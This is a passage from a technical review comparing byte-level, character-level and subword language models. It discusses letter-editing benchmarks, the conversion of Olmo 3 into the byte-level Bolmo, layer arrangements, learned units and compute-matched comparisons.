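| Task | English | English as bytes | English in Amharic characters | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
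| Insert a letter | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Insert a word | 96.6 | 1.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Swap two letters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 93.7 |
| Swap two words | 90.9 | 6.6 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 75.2 | 39.4 | 98.0 | 96.4 |

A subword model can therefore edit letters almost perfectly under some conditions. Edman and colleagues think that knowing a language makes this editing harder, because models tend to write real words and "thebreb" isn't one. A model that doesn't recognise the words doesn't have this tendency.

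But the coded English both separates the letters and makes the words unfamiliar. Writing English as bytes separates the letters without hiding the words, but the input is unusual, and the model often produced random capitals, extra spaces or a string of ones. It still edited letters better than it did with ordinary tokens, so separate letters probably help. Testing this properly would require a model trained to read English as bytes. Reading bytes isn't enough by itself, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged only 41.9% on Amharic.

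EXECUTE also tests whether models can break characters into their components. The best model did this correctly for only 16.4% of Chinese characters. Reading bytes wouldn't reveal these components, since UTF-8 encodes each character as a whole.

### Converting a subword model to bytes

Training a byte-level model from scratch discards the work put into existing subword models. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. They kept Olmo's transformer as the global model and built a byte encoder, a boundary predictor and a byte decoder around it.

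The boundary predictor had to imitate Olmo's tokenizer so that the transformer would receive familiar units. This is difficult without access to later bytes, because "flower" could continue as "flowers", which might be one token, or as "flowerbed", which might be two. H-Net's predictor uses only the current and earlier bytes, but Bolmo's can also use the next byte when it processes a prompt.

In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy of predicted token ends from 96.0% to 99.2%. The model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 42.5 to 55.6, compared with 59.3 for the original subword model. The few boundaries it still got wrong explained most of the remaining gap.

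When Bolmo writes, the next byte doesn't exist yet. The decoder therefore chooses from 512 symbols, two for each byte, one of which also marks the end of a patch. These marks make it possible to compare Bolmo's predictions exactly with Olmo's. Without them, the letters l, o, w could be the token "low" or the start of "lower". With them, the probability of the token "low" should equal

P(l) × P(o) × P(w with an end mark),

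where each probability takes the preceding bytes into account and the l and o have no end mark.

The conversion had two stages. In the first, the researchers froze the transformer and trained only the new parts to reproduce Olmo's behaviour, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. They trained the encoder to produce patch vectors that had the same effect as Olmo's token embeddings after four layers of the transformer. This worked much better than matching the embeddings directly. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes, which they estimated to be less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

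The training text included about 75 million tokens of exercises in the style of CUTE, made from words that don't appear in the test. Bolmo's scores are therefore not a fair comparison with the original Olmo 3, which hadn't seen these exercises. To separate the two effects, Minixhofer and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 itself on the same mixture for 39.3 billion tokens:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
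|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo scored 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE, but the subword model also gained 16 of those points when given the same extra training. The switch to bytes accounts for at most the other 5.7 points, since Bolmo also had the first stage of training, which the subword model did not. The extra training also caused most of Bolmo's losses on other tests. Bolmo's programming average rose because it more often solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. But on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it solved fewer on a single attempt than Olmo 3 (40.6% against 49.0%).

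Byte-level input wasn't enough for good results on CUTE. BLT, with 7 billion parameters, scored 52.3, below the original Olmo 3. Two versions of H-Net scored 17.4 and 24.2, while OLMo 2, a subword model of similar size, scored 27.5. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that training on more text may have compensated for Olmo 3's tokenization. They also found that their own converted models didn't learn character skills in such a short training run without the exercises.

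Bolmo is somewhat slower than Olmo 3, the model it was made from, at about 125 bytes per second compared with 150. Training it to use longer patches can make it faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. A subword model would need a larger vocabulary to lengthen its tokens that much, and choosing from so many tokens eventually takes more time than the longer tokens save.

None of the benchmarks isolates the problem of prompts that end inside a token. Bolmo no longer uses the subword tokenizer to read text, which should reduce the problem. But its boundaries depend on the next byte, so they still reveal a little about that byte.

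### Which layers need to see bytes

Edman and Fraser (2026) suspected that grouping bytes into patches limited these models' performance on CUTE. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, they trained models from scratch with different arrangements of byte-level and word-level layers. A byte-level layer updates every position, while a word-level layer updates only one position per word, located using the spaces.

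Their larger models had 24 layers and trained on 4 billion words. The researchers then trained each one further in two ways, either on editing exercises alone or on ordinary text with 1% exercises. Training speed in the table is relative to the plain byte model:

| Layers | CUTE, exercises only | CUTE, 1% exercises | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All byte-level | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| 12 word-level, most byte-level layers before them | 91.7 | 51.2 | 1.5 |
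| 18 word-level, alternating with byte-level | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| 18 word-level, most byte-level layers after them | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

The plain byte model did best in both tests. The arrangement in the fourth row, the closest to BLT and Bolmo, did worst when the exercises were only a small part of the text. But it reached 92% with exercises alone, so grouping doesn't make letter editing impossible. It seems to make the skill harder to learn or keep when most of the text is something else.

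In a smaller set of models, with 12 layers, byte-level attention mattered more than byte-level feed-forward networks. Edman and Fraser kept the first and last layers at the byte level and varied the ten in between. After training on exercises alone, the model with only word-level processing in those ten layers scored 0%. With byte-level attention and word-level feed-forward networks it scored 64.0%, and with word-level attention and byte-level feed-forward networks it scored 1.4%. The plain byte model scored 94.0%.

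Attention probably matters more because editing a word is mostly copying. To turn "there" into "thebreb", a model has to find each letter of the original in turn and keep track of its place. Only attention can fetch letters from other positions, so layers that run it only once per word can't look up most letters individually.

The models saw the same text but used different amounts of computation, which could have favoured bytes. However, the 12-layer byte model averaged 62.6 over the two tests, beating two of the larger grouped models (59.0 and 54.9) with roughly an eighth of the compute. It also beat the larger subword model, which averaged 39.7. On general benchmarks, the 12-layer byte and subword models scored similarly, at 41.2 and 42.4. Edman and Fraser trained only on English, and the results may differ at the scale of commercial models.

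### The units that models form

Byte-level models have to discover units for themselves, so their units could differ from those in a subword vocabulary. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a plain byte model with 1 billion parameters copy strings of several English words without spaces. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and the model used the same position while writing several letters in a row. It apparently collected information about each word at the end of that word, as subword models do when a word is split into pieces.

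The researchers then tested whether later layers could work with such units alone. They used a smaller byte model to divide the text into groups of about four bytes, then replaced the vectors in each group with their average. When they did this in layers 21 to 27 of 28, without retraining, results on several tasks stayed close to normal. The same treatment badly damaged a subword model, though merging four subwords combines far more text than merging four bytes.

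Vemula and Krishnamurthy compared two designs that learn to split text while predicting it, an H-Net with about 3 million parameters and a subword segmental language model (SSLM). The SSLM adds up the probabilities of all the ways to split a text, so splits that make prediction easier gain weight during training. It learned to split "reaping" into "reap" and "ing".

The SSLMs and H-Net learned very different units. The SSLMs' units matched the meaningful parts of words better than BPE's did, though not as well as those of some tokenizers built with word structure in mind. H-Net's agreement with word parts was below 0.1 in all 18 languages, where 1 is perfect, and its units had almost no overlap with those of ordinary tokenizers. But Vemula and Krishnamurthy mention that H-Net mostly split text at spaces. If so, it mainly learned whole words, which score badly on a test of splits inside words.

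Some of their figures for H-Net are hard to reconcile. They report an average of 17 to 18.5 characters per unit in languages with non-Latin scripts, but also 5 to 5.5 units per word in languages such as Tamil, which would make the average Tamil word over 80 characters long. The lengths may be in bytes, since a Tamil character takes three, but the two figures still wouldn't agree.

The researchers gave the SSLMs a list of 10,000 frequent words to start with. To test whether the learned splits were useful, Vemula and Krishnamurthy split text with an SSLM, trained ordinary tokenizers on the result and used them in small BERT models. Perplexity, which measures how many options a model is effectively choosing between at each token, fell from 9.84 to 3.81 in English.

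Perplexity per token, like loss per token, can't be compared between tokenizers, so this apparently large improvement may not be real. Results on practical tasks hardly changed. In English sentiment analysis, for example, models with three ordinary tokenizers scored 83.6% to 85.6%, and those with SSLM splits scored 84.2% to 85.7%.

### Learning what counts as a word

A subword model receives many words ready-made, while a character-level model has to learn which strings are words. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, compared the two with a test from psychology, in which people decide which of two strings is a real word. The models chose between pairs such as "sending" and "monding", and an answer counted as correct if the model found the real word less surprising. Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained small Llama models on 10 million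 words of English and tested them with and without a sentence for context:

| Model | Parameters | Common words, no context | Rare words, no context | Common words in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 2.5 million | 70.9% | 58.4% | 86.7% |
| Subword | 30 million | 83.6% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| Character | 0.5 million | 97.6% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| Character | 21.9 million | 99.0% | 93.3% | 99.8% |

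Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that their smallest character model recognised common words better than any subword model they tested, including one trained on 825 gigabytes of text. During training, the character models learned common words first and grammar later, as children do, while the subword models improved on both at the same time. They conclude that subword models depend on context to recognise words.

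The scoring may have put the subword models at a disadvantage, because it averaged surprise over the tokens in a string. Suppose "sending" is one token with a surprise of 13 bits, while "monding" consists of "mond", with 16 bits, and "ing", with 2. The nonword is less likely overall, at 18 bits, but its average is only 9, so the model is marked wrong. This can't happen with a character model, because each nonword has as many letters as the real word.

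This could explain why a subword version of GPT-2 chose correctly for 79.1% of rare words but only 35.6% of common ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Common words are more likely to be single tokens, which the average penalises. Adding up the surprise instead would favour these words, since Lesci and colleagues found that having its own token makes a string more probable. This makes it difficult to test the two kinds of model in the same way, and the real gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

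The evidence so far suggests that byte and character models learn many of the same words as subword models. They have to learn the units that a tokenizer would supply, but their input shows how each word is spelled. None of these studies directly tested whether the two kinds of model learn different concepts.

### What equal comparisons show

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the resources each approach needs, because they trained byte and subword models of many sizes with similar architectures. The byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of compute.

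The byte models had the two training aids and the subword models didn't, so the result for equal parameters may exaggerate the benefit of bytes. But the aids can't explain why the subword models did better at equal compute. The byte models also did more computation on each stretch of text. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times, most of the gap in prediction closed, and these models answered more questions correctly than the standard byte models. Much of the apparent advantage of bytes in general prediction therefore comes from extra computation.

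On CUTE's letter-editing tasks, however, the fine-tuned byte models scored over 99% at every size, starting at 200 million parameters. The fine-tuned subword models scored 69.9% at that size and 80.8% with 3 billion parameters.

BLT and H-Net reduce the computation needed to process bytes, and both matched subword models at equal training compute in their developers' tests. The result depends on how one counts computation. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that the H-Net comparison counted looking up a token's embedding as a large multiplication, though in practice the lookup takes almost no computation. This overstated the subword model's computation by up to about 25%. In Minixhofer and colleagues' tests, the number of calculations also didn't reliably predict speed, because hardware performs some kinds of calculation much faster than others.

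Comparisons between finished models are less informative. Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher than BLT on science questions, but it started from a recent subword model trained on different data. Stated sizes can be misleading too. The version of BLT described as having 1 billion parameters has 4.5 billion if you count its table of vectors for byte strings.

Byte-level models might also become more efficient to run because most bytes are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the loss was close to zero for many bytes and concentrated near the boundaries of the units the model had formed. They used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large byte model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted tokens as the subword model. But if a subword covers about four bytes, the accepted drafts contained slightly less text, so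 the higher number of accepted tokens alone doesn't make up for the longer sequences.
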